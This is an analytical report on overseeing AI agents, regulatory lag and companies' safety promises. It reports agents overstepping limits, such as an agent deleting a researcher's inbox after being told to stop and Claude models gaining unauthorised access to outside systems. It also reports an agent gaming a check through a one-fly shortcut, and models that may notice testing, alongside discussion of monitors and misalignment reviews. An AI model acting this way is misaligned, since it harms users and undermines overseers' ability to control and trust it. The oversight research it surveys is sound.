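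The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial processes. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to supervise it and step in when it fails. But people gain the experience to step in by doing the routine work, so better automation can leave them less able to handle the failures that remain. Passi and Singh apply this to agents, arguing that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because its user becomes complacent.

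The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some support to this. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. They did more than the required test in 65 of the 71 cases, but they often checked the wrong thing. One agent-written billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose the mistake. Some participants asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases, participants' tests exposed the error but they failed to recognise it.

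A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the agent had plainly failed, but in only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this result is only suggestive. The share of errors fixed rose from 28% to 51% after participants saw their first-round results. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

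Hossain and colleagues cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which describes an interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster but increased their false confidence. A company therefore can't judge how well its reviewers catch errors by asking them how sure they are.

### Speed, unclear reasons and irreversible actions

Agents can make many small decisions a minute, and Browne and colleagues doubt that anyone can keep up. Slowing an agent to a human pace would solve this problem but remove much of the reason for using one.

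The record of what an agent did can be too long to be useful. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a 7,230-word log for an answer of two city names. An agent's own explanation can't reliably replace the log.

Checking only the answer can fail too. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the automatic test, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

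Discovering a problem late is of little use when the action can't be undone. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an incident in which an AI safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. She had written her condition as an instruction, which the model could fail to follow, and no separate software enforced it.

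Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that about 0.8% appeared irreversible in a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Almost half of the sample was software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version, so the share may be higher for agents that send emails and make payments. Even at 0.8%, an agent that took 200 actions a day would take one or two irreversible ones.

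### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an agent asks for approval of 200 actions a day, and two of them (1%) are harmful. If the reviewer looks at every action and catches 60% of the harmful ones, an average of 0.8 harmful actions a day get through.

Suppose software ranks the actions by risk and shows the reviewer only the top 20. These contain 90% of the harmful actions, or 1.8 a day. With fewer requests to consider, the reviewer catches 90% of those, or 1.62. The reviewer misses the other 0.18 and never sees the 0.2 that the software left out, so 0.38 harmful actions a day get through. The reviewer checks a tenth as many actions as before and lets through less than half as many harmful ones.

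All of these numbers are invented, and the result depends on two of them, the share *r* of harmful actions that the software shows the reviewer and the share *c* of those that the reviewer catches. Each day, 2 × (1 − *rc*) harmful actions get through. Selective review stops more of them than full review only if *rc* is more than 0.6, the share that the reviewer caught when looking at everything.

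| Assumption | Harmful actions that get through per day |
|---|---|
| Reviewer sees all 200 and catches 60% | 0.80 |
| Top 20 contain 90% of harmful actions; reviewer catches 90% | 0.38 |
| Top 20 contain 90%, but reviewer still catches only 60% | 0.92 |
| Top 20 contain only 60%; reviewer catches 90% | 0.92 |
| Reviewer sees all 200 and catches 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | 1.73 |

The calculation also treats all harmful actions as equally bad. If the 0.2 that the software hides include the worst ones, selective review could result in more damage even though it lets fewer harmful actions through. An attacker who knew how the software ranked actions could try to make a harmful one look routine.

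Reviewers don't automatically improve when they see fewer requests, although there is good reason to expect them to. At the 33 seconds per decision that Hossain and colleagues measured for their best display, 200 requests would take almost two hours and 20 would take 11 minutes. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven that overstepped. Although the model missed none of the oversteps, the second group blocked 54% of them, compared with 60% in the first.

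Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so selective review could help more over a long day. People may also have welcomed some of the extra actions, such as phoning the airport to confirm the flight, which most participants allowed. Still, a company planning to rely on selective review should test whether it raises reviewers' catch rate, for example by planting harmful requests as Anthropic did.

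### Moving oversight away from single actions

A common reply is that people don't need to approve each action. They can set limits beforehand, agree on a plan, watch the work and step in, or review it later. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) already combined these methods.

In Anthropic's field data, new users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching and intervening, and it advises governments not to require approval of every action.

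However, the interruptions are weak evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. And programmers can run code to see whether it works, while someone whose agent has chosen a pension can't test the choice that way.

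**Limits.** A third group in Yan's experiment set standing rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This group did worst, blocking only 97 of 245 oversteps (40%), because 81% of their rules were "ask", which left the decision for later, and they then approved two-thirds of the oversteps they saw. The "never" rules blocked all 31 oversteps they covered. Participants in this group felt as much in control as the others did.

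Firm limits worked, but few people set them. Choosing "never" for spending would also have blocked purchases people wanted, and the four categories included no intermediate option, such as a limit on the amount. Some participants joined this group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. When people supervised through a plan, the agent took fewer problematic actions, but people weren't correspondingly better at stopping the ones that still occurred. Agreeing on a plan seems to prevent some problematic actions, but it doesn't replace a way to catch the rest.

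**Automated checks.** Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the company had shown the 1,053 testers. The testers had caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Nobody assigned these users to one method or the other, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

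The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constantly asking people for approval doesn't keep them safe, but he notes that the check still misses 11% of dangerous commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes some of its customers working this way. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each step by hand when the agent touches live infrastructure, and one at Garner Health doesn't let the agent message other people without approval.

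**Sampling and later review.** Reviewers can also check a random selection of finished actions. With the invented numbers above, a reviewer who examined 20 random actions a day and caught 90% of the harmful ones would find 0.18 a day, or about five a month. That is far too few to protect anyone from a particular action, but sampling could reveal a recurring fault or show that an update had made the agent worse. It would also catch harm that a risk ranking consistently missed.

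Reviewing the whole record can reveal more, as it did with the fruit flies, if someone has the time and expertise to read it. Both methods suit mistakes that people can reverse. A saver who reads the log at the end of the week can reinstate a standing order that the agent cancelled, but may not be able to recover money that it locked away for two years. The agent should still ask before making a transfer like that, and say how long the money will be unavailable.

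## How far rules lag behind agents

People miss many of an agent's mistakes even when it asks for their approval, so they also need rules that make companies build safer agents. In the European Union, the main duties for high-risk AI systems will start to apply in December 2027, more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed them. Since the proposal, AI has gone from writing short passages of text to finishing a day's programming by itself.

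The harm from a gap that long depends on what older laws cover in the meantime and on whether an earlier rule would have been a good one.

### The stages of a new rule

Before officials can draft a rule, someone has to notice a harm. Legislators then amend and adopt the draft. On a technical subject, standards bodies also have to turn the law's general duties into specifications that companies can check their products against. The duties then start to apply, but enforcement usually comes later still, because a regulator needs staff, evidence and a company to investigate. The stages can overlap, but a delay in one often holds up the next. The EU AI Act has been through most of these stages.

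| Stage | What happened with the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| Noticing a harm | The Commission described the risks of AI in a white paper in February 2020 |
| Drafting | The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 |
| Adoption | Negotiators agreed on a text in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024 |
| Technical standards | Standards for high-risk systems were still incomplete in June 2026 |
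| Application | Bans on some uses began in February 2025 and duties for general-purpose models in August 2025; high-risk duties begin in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Enforcement | The EU's AI Office gained its full enforcement role in August 2026; enforcement of the high-risk duties has to wait until they apply |

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products start on 2 August 2028. The Council gave the change its final approval on 29 June, less than five weeks before the old deadline. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that companies had worried about that deadline because they lacked standards and technical guidelines.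 The European Commission said the new dates would help ensure that standards were in place before the duties began.

The lag was partly a political choice, not only a result of late standards, because the EU included the postponement in a package meant to reduce the burden on companies and help Europe compete. Legislators can evidently move fast on a narrow change that most of them support. The package took only about seven months to go from proposal to final approval, while the Act had taken more than three years. It included a new ban on AI systems that generate nude images of real people, which applies from December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the package.

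Other deadlines moved in both directions. Developers got three months' grace instead of six to make AI-generated content identifiable. National authorities got until August 2027 to set up sandboxes, in which a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision. This delays a tool that could help regulators learn about agents early. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, reported that the Act's general application date stayed at 2 August 2026.

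Even after the new dates, the high-risk duties won't cover every agent. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. These duties might therefore still not apply to an agent that moves someone's savings at the end of 2027.

### How fast agents are improving

METR defines an agent's "time horizon" as the length of task the agent completes about half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

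The choice of tasks affects these figures. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed others. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The estimates for single models are also rough. METR estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a likely range from 170 to 729. It had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

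According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job. Most of the tasks tested are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours, but on test tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

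In May 2026 METR added a warning that it can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. The best agents are now too capable for the test, so a regulator who wanted to base a rule on time horizons would need a harder test.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the work that the company's own researchers give to agents. It reports that in March 2026, agents working unaided completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that in October they completed 46%. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), these agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

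That success rate doubled in seven months, close to METR's long-run doubling time. The two figures measure different things, and only a time horizon can in principle keep doubling, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave agents as they learned what agents do well.

### A formula for the gap

If a rule takes *L* months and capability doubles every *D* months, capability doubles *L*/*D* times before the rule applies, growing by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*).

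For the AI Act, *L* is 80 months, from April 2021 to December 2027. METR rounds its long-run doubling time to seven months, so *D* is 7. Over that period, the length of task agents can handle would double 11.4 times, growing by a factor of about 2,760. If agents could handle one-minute tasks when the Commission proposed the Act, they could handle 46-hour tasks by the time the high-risk duties began.

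The result looks precise, but it changes enormously with small changes to the inputs.

| Lag (*L*) | Doubling time (*D*) | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 80 months, from proposal to application | 7 months | 2,760 times |
| 80 months | 196 days (trend since 2019) | 5,500 times |
| 80 months | 131 days (trend since 2023) | 390,000 times |
| 80 months | 89 days (trend since 2024) | 170 million times |
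| 40 months, from entry into force to application | 7 months | 50 times |
| 29 months, from the launch of ChatGPT's agent mode to application | 7 months | 18 times |

The first two rows use the same trend, but rounding 196 days up to seven months halves the answer. The fourth row extends a trend based on about two years of data over almost seven years, which would turn a one-minute task into one that takes a person more than 300 years.

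The starting date matters just as much. Lawmakers were still amending the Act in 2023, so its text is younger than the 80 months suggest. For consumer agents alone, a more natural starting point is July 2025, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode, and using that date lowers the factor to 18.

More importantly, task length doesn't measure how agents affect people's decisions. Shopping agents showed bias when choosing among eight products, and chatbots reinforced false beliefs, although neither requires a long time horizon. Some risks, such as manipulation by sellers, may even shrink as models improve.

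Agents' effects on decisions also depend on how many people use them, what users let them do and whether users can reverse the results. An agent that becomes ten times more capable but still needs approval for every payment may have less effect than a weak one that millions of people allow to spend freely. The formula shows that more change happens during a fixed delay as a technology develops faster, but it can't show how much protection people lose.

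### What a financial regulator can see

Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the FCA, told technology and finance companies in a June speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, that "legislation will never keep up" (Rathi, 2026). His example was "buy now, pay later" credit, which lets shoppers pay in instalments and took about six years to come under FCA regulation. But in 2022, before that regulation began, the FCA used general consumer law to get four lenders to change contract terms that it thought might be unfair.

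In October, Rathi argued that regulators should focus on results rather than try to keep up by writing rules faster. He described the temptation as "Write more rules, but do it damned well faster" (Lyon, 2026, *Threats to financial system 'on steroids' after AI boom, FCA chief warns*). In June, he had said that the FCA would still need detailed rules in some areas.

This approach suits the FCA because it already has broad powers over the firms it regulates, including under the Consumer Duty. A regulator with narrower powers would find it harder to copy. The approach also gives the regulator more discretion, which may make it harder for firms to predict what it will object to. Rathi has an interest in that discretion, but he could still be right about the speed of legislation.

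The FCA also plans to speed up its own work by becoming an "agentic regulator" that uses AI to automate more supervision and intervene sooner, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes a global survey of AI in finance, which warns that the gap will keep widening unless supervisors adopt agents themselves. Automated supervision could find problems faster, but staff would then have to oversee the FCA's agents as well as the banks'. Part of the solution may still have to come from Parliament. *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA* (Salem and Borley, 2026) argues that the Financial Services and Markets Bill could make the regulator faster.

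Regulators also need to know how widely firms use agents, and that information lags too. The Bank of England and the FCA survey financial firms about AI every two years. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022. The 2026 survey covers agents, and firms had until 31 July to respond, as Burges Salmon noted. If capability doubles every seven months, it grows about elevenfold between surveys. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still relies on the 75% figure from 2024.

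Other surveys report different adoption rates. More than 80% of financial firms were adopting AI, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026). The UK government's survey from early 2025, which the adoption plan also cites, found that 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. Much of the difference probably comes from which firms responded. Across the economy, larger firms were more than twice as likely as smaller ones to use AI, and the government's figure includes estate agents and other property firms.

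All of these surveys count firms, so a bank with one small pilot counts the same as one whose agents serve a million customers. A regulator who knew the exact percentage still would not know how many people's savings decisions an agent had made or influenced.

### Does the law really lag this far?

The AI Act's dates show how long one new law has taken. Agents were still subject to other laws in the meantime, because most laws on fraud, contracts, consumer protection and data apply whatever technology a company uses. For example, a company that misleads customers can break consumer law whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

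Regulators can also act within weeks. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched and ten days after a software bug exposed some users' data, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

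But the Italian authority could move quickly because it was enforcing an existing law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which the Commission had proposed in 2012 and which had applied since 2018. Its case was about personal data and the protection of children, and it could not have used the same powers to make ChatGPT give sound financial advice. Regulators can act this fast only when an older law happens to cover the harm.

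Guidance is usually quicker than legislation because a regulator can publish it without a vote in parliament. In June 2026, Rathi promised that a publication on good and poor uses of AI would follow July's Mills Review later in the year. But guidance can still be late. Companies worried about the AI Act's original deadline partly because they lacked technical guidelines. Companies can also ignore guidance unless a regulator ties it to an existing duty.

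Comparing rules with the pace of technology overlooks that a faster rule can be a worse one. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind today's agents. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, while the EU was still negotiating, and lawmakers added such rules before they adopted the Act. If they had passed the original proposal within a year, companies would have spent money complying with a law that largely failed to cover the next generation of AI.

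Waiting only partly solved the problem. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the final Act still suits agents poorly, partly because it relies on dividing responsibility clearly between developers and deployers. Lawmakers knew more in 2024 than in 2021, but agents were only beginning to spread, so they still faced Collingridge's dilemma.

One response is to write rules that change as agents do. In *Agile AI governance* (2026), a World Economic Forum article, Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga argue that the most serious risks emerge after release, as systems adapt and interact. They propose replacing periodic audits with continuous monitoring, and making some rules adjust automatically when measured effects cross a preset threshold. For example, a rule on shopping agents could require extra checks if complaints about unwanted purchases doubled.

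Such a rule could react within days, but someone would still have to choose what to measure. If an agent hides good options from its users, few will know enough to complain, and complaints will never reach the rule's threshold. Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga write that organisations with systematic monitoring have fewer delays, but they give no figures. Banifatemi works for Cognizant, whose monitoring product the article recommends as an example.

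The pacing problem is therefore real, but its size depends on the type of harm. It is smallest for familiar harms, such as fraud or data leaks, because regulators already have powers to act and know what to look for. Rules lag furthest behind on effects that existing law barely covers. For example, an agent may break no clear rule by favouring the top row of a page or by leaving its user less able to compare savings accounts. Neither effect is likely to produce the kind of incident that prompted the Italian authority to act.

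### Slowing the technology instead

If lawmakers can't write rules much faster, they could try to slow the technology. The formula depends only on the ratio of *L* to *D*, so doubling capability's doubling time (*D*) has the same effect as halving the time it takes to make a rule (*L*). With the AI Act's figures, either change would cut growth during the lag from about 2,760-fold to about 50-fold. A complete pause would stop the gap from growing.

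US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would ban AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

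The case for a pause is strongest if harm could be catastrophic or irreversible, since better rules would come too late. A law is more likely to work than voluntary restraint, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals. A pause would also give regulators time to study agents that people already use. For example, they could learn whether savers notice bad choices before new models made the results out of date.

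Opponents object first to the bill's scope. As its title suggests, the Reason article argues that the ban would cover existing systems. A broad legal definition of dangerous AI covers useful products, but companies have a reason to design around a narrow one. A US law also wouldn't stop developers in other countries, and people could keep using models they had already downloaded. Supporters could reply that an international agreement has to start somewhere, but until one existed, the pause would slow some developers more than others.

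A pause would also hurt users. Savers in poor accounts would wait longer for agents good enough to trust, and people would be left with current models even where newer ones were harder to manipulate. The EU has delayed its high-risk duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months, but the extra time will help only if standards bodies and regulators use it. Legislation could also be slow to take effect. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

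A pause in development is also poorly suited to limiting agents' effects on everyday decisions, because companies could continue to put existing models into banking apps and online shops. Most of the effects that researchers have measured so far came from models already on the market. Lawmakers who wanted time to deal with those effects could instead delay particular uses, for example by barring agents from making irreversible transfers without approval until regulators had seen trial results. That would do little about the dangers of superintelligence, but it would slow the handover of decisions to agents while developers continued to improve their models.

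## What companies promise and how well they keep to it

Until binding rules catch up, users depend heavily on written promises that developers draft and can revise themselves. Researchers have scored companies' conduct against such promises, and in 2026 METR reviewed several of Anthropic's claims about the risks of its own models. Nearly all of this scrutiny concerns catastrophes, such as an AI helping someone build a biological weapon, and very little concerns whether people who use agents still make their own choices.

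### How a company governs itself

A developer's safety framework lists the dangers the developer considers severe, sets the capability levels at which a model needs extra safeguards, and describes those safeguards. A separate specification of model behaviour covers ordinary use, including when an agent should refuse a request or ask before acting. Usage policies prohibit customers from using the model for purposes such as fraud.

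Staff test each new model against the thresholds, and managers decide whether to release it. The company then monitors how people use the model and changes its rules as it learns more. Anthropic, for instance, builds its models, writes and revises the standard for them, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and judges whether they meet it. It publishes the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the changes the company had made to the policy since its previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, and new rules on how outsiders review the reports. It also has a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment.

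Most of a safety framework would not apply to the agent that moves someone's savings, because losing access to a house deposit isn't the kind of catastrophe these frameworks mainly address. The specification might instruct the agent to ask before an irreversible transfer, and the usage policy might require the bank to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI. Whether the agent asks would depend on how well the developer had trained and tested it.

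### What companies say about agents and their users

Anthropic and OpenAI address users' decisions mainly in their specifications. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out manipulating people. It accepts users' reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection. Claude can therefore write code for someone who wants a working program, but should respond differently to someone who wants to learn programming. In September 2025, OpenAI added guidance to its Model Spec telling agents to stay within a scope of autonomy that the user has agreed to. A month later, it added guidance against encouraging emotional reliance on the assistant.

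These documents describe how a model should behave, but training may not fully achieve that. Sharma and colleagues found Claude reinforcing false beliefs in conversations that took place a month before Anthropic published the constitution, so their findings can't show whether the constitution helped.

Safety frameworks treat manipulation less consistently. OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion as a severe risk until April 2025, when the company left the subject to its Model Spec and usage policies. Google DeepMind has since added manipulation to its framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. But Google's framework addresses models that could change many people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A shopping agent that favours the top row of a page would fall far below that threshold.

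The institute also credits Meta with adding provisions on loss of control. In safety frameworks, that phrase usually refers to people losing control of a very capable AI rather than of an everyday decision such as a purchase. Microsoft's February 2025 framework covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, so it too offered little protection to someone whose agent chose a bad savings account.

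Companies can change how much control users have by updating a product, as Anthropic did when it replaced most approval prompts in Claude Code with an automated check. Anthropic had test results to support the change, but a company with a worse argument could make a similar change just as easily.

### The case for relying on companies

Developers know their models best and hold the records of what the models did. In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, because a mistake had connected the tests to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no new case as serious as the four already known. A regulator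 would have struggled to run this search without the company's data and computing power.

The company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had been less thorough and missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic discovered that incident only while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The investigation depended on access to the records, and the prospect of sharing them with an outside reader improved it.

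Companies can also act quickly. After a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to improve safety (Ajeya Cotra, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). No legislature could have ordered and enforced such a slowdown as quickly.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a responsible company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry, which he calls a "race to the top". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed ways the company fell short. Amodei cited safety measures that he said had cost Anthropic a lot commercially, including support for a California AI law, strict biological safeguards, a delayed model release and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.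 Mowshowitz agrees that these were costly, but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

Amodei's theory also gives Anthropic a reason to keep up with its rivals, because he believes the company has far more influence at the frontier than behind it. The theory can therefore justify dropping a safety measure that would make the company fall behind.

Alyssa Wong, in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, points out that doctors and lawyers in many countries effectively govern themselves while keeping high professional standards. But their professional bodies can often end a member's career, and no AI industry group has comparable power over developers.

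Customers give companies some reason to be careful. A developer whose agent deletes a client's code is likely to lose the client. There is much less pressure when people can't see the harm, as with the weaker agents in Project Deal. Self-governance is therefore likely to work better for obvious failures than for subtle effects on people's choices.

### The case against

Companies can abandon a promise when it becomes expensive to keep. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have created a lasting replacement.

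Calvin criticized the third version of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. He has a point, since a company that paused alone might let a less careful one take the lead. But a pledge that depends on competitors is weakest under intense competition, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

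Companies' incentives may be worse when it comes to effects on users. A company that earns money from subscriptions, advertising or sales can gain when people consult its agent more often and question it less. Users may not push back, given how often they approved of potentially disempowering exchanges in the study by Sharma and colleagues. There is little public evidence of how often companies act on this incentive to encourage deference.

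### How companies score

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked whether the 16 companies had kept them. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company and agreed on about 76% of the scores. The whole team settled the rest.

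On average, companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. The weakest area was protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model. The average there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and audio, with an average of 92%, but some got full marks because they made no such products.

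A score of zero meant that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise, so the company could have kept it without saying so. Secrecy about how model weights are protected is understandable, because publishing every security measure could help an attacker. Secrecy about rewards for outsiders who report flaws is harder to explain, because these schemes work better when people know about them, yet companies averaged 34% in this area.

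Vague wording may have made other scores too generous. The companies promised to protect children, and Meta got the point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also don't measure the commitments' effect, since companies may have done much of what they promised anyway. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74% and the other companies 41%. But the members were the biggest developers, with the most staff and public attention, so membership may not explain the gap.

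The *AI Safety Index* uses more recent evidence, up to 3 June 2026, and differs in grading companies on how good their safety practices were, regardless of what they had promised. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Both reviews put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three.

| Company | White House indicators met (evidence to December 2024) | *AI Safety Index* (evidence to June 2026) |
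|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 77% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | Not included |
| Meta | 67% | Fourth of nine |

The two columns aren't on the same scale, so they don't show that companies got worse. A company could keep every promise and still get a poor grade if it had promised too little. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic's score as 2.66, OpenAI's as 2.28 and Google DeepMind's as 2.01 on a scale where a B is worth 3. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall.

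The Future of Life Institute's grades varied widely by subject. In its two-page summary, the highest grade was B+ for sharing information but only D+ for existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed. The institute also campaigns for tighter control of AI. Its grades are best read as informed opinions, whereas anyone can check Wang and colleagues' scores against published documents.

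### What METR found when it checked Anthropic's claims

Readers can't tell from published documents whether a company's account of its own risks is right. METR's reviews go further because Anthropic let METR see nonpublic material. In four reviews during 2026, METR often accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence for it weak.

In February, Anthropic reported that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed in May, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. Later evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded it. Anthropic had based its judgment mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The company had also counted one missing answer as a "no", in a survey where each answer is worth about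 six percentage points.

In its March review of a report on sabotage by AI, METR (2026) warned that models may notice that they are being tested, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". In October, Nikola Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the company's methods would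 detect a higher risk. If they are right, the main reason to think the risk is low will disappear as models become more capable.

The October review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it or remove any part, but removed nothing. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

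METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. Anthropic had set its own early warning threshold, measured its models and decided that they fell short of it, but METR, an outside reviewer that saw much of the same evidence, thought the models might already have crossed it in July.

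The public can't settle that disagreement because most of the evidence that METR found most informative is missing from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the November review. Anthropic removed it, saying that it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

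Companies can also fail to apply safeguards they have announced. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but outsiders could not have known about it for most of a year.

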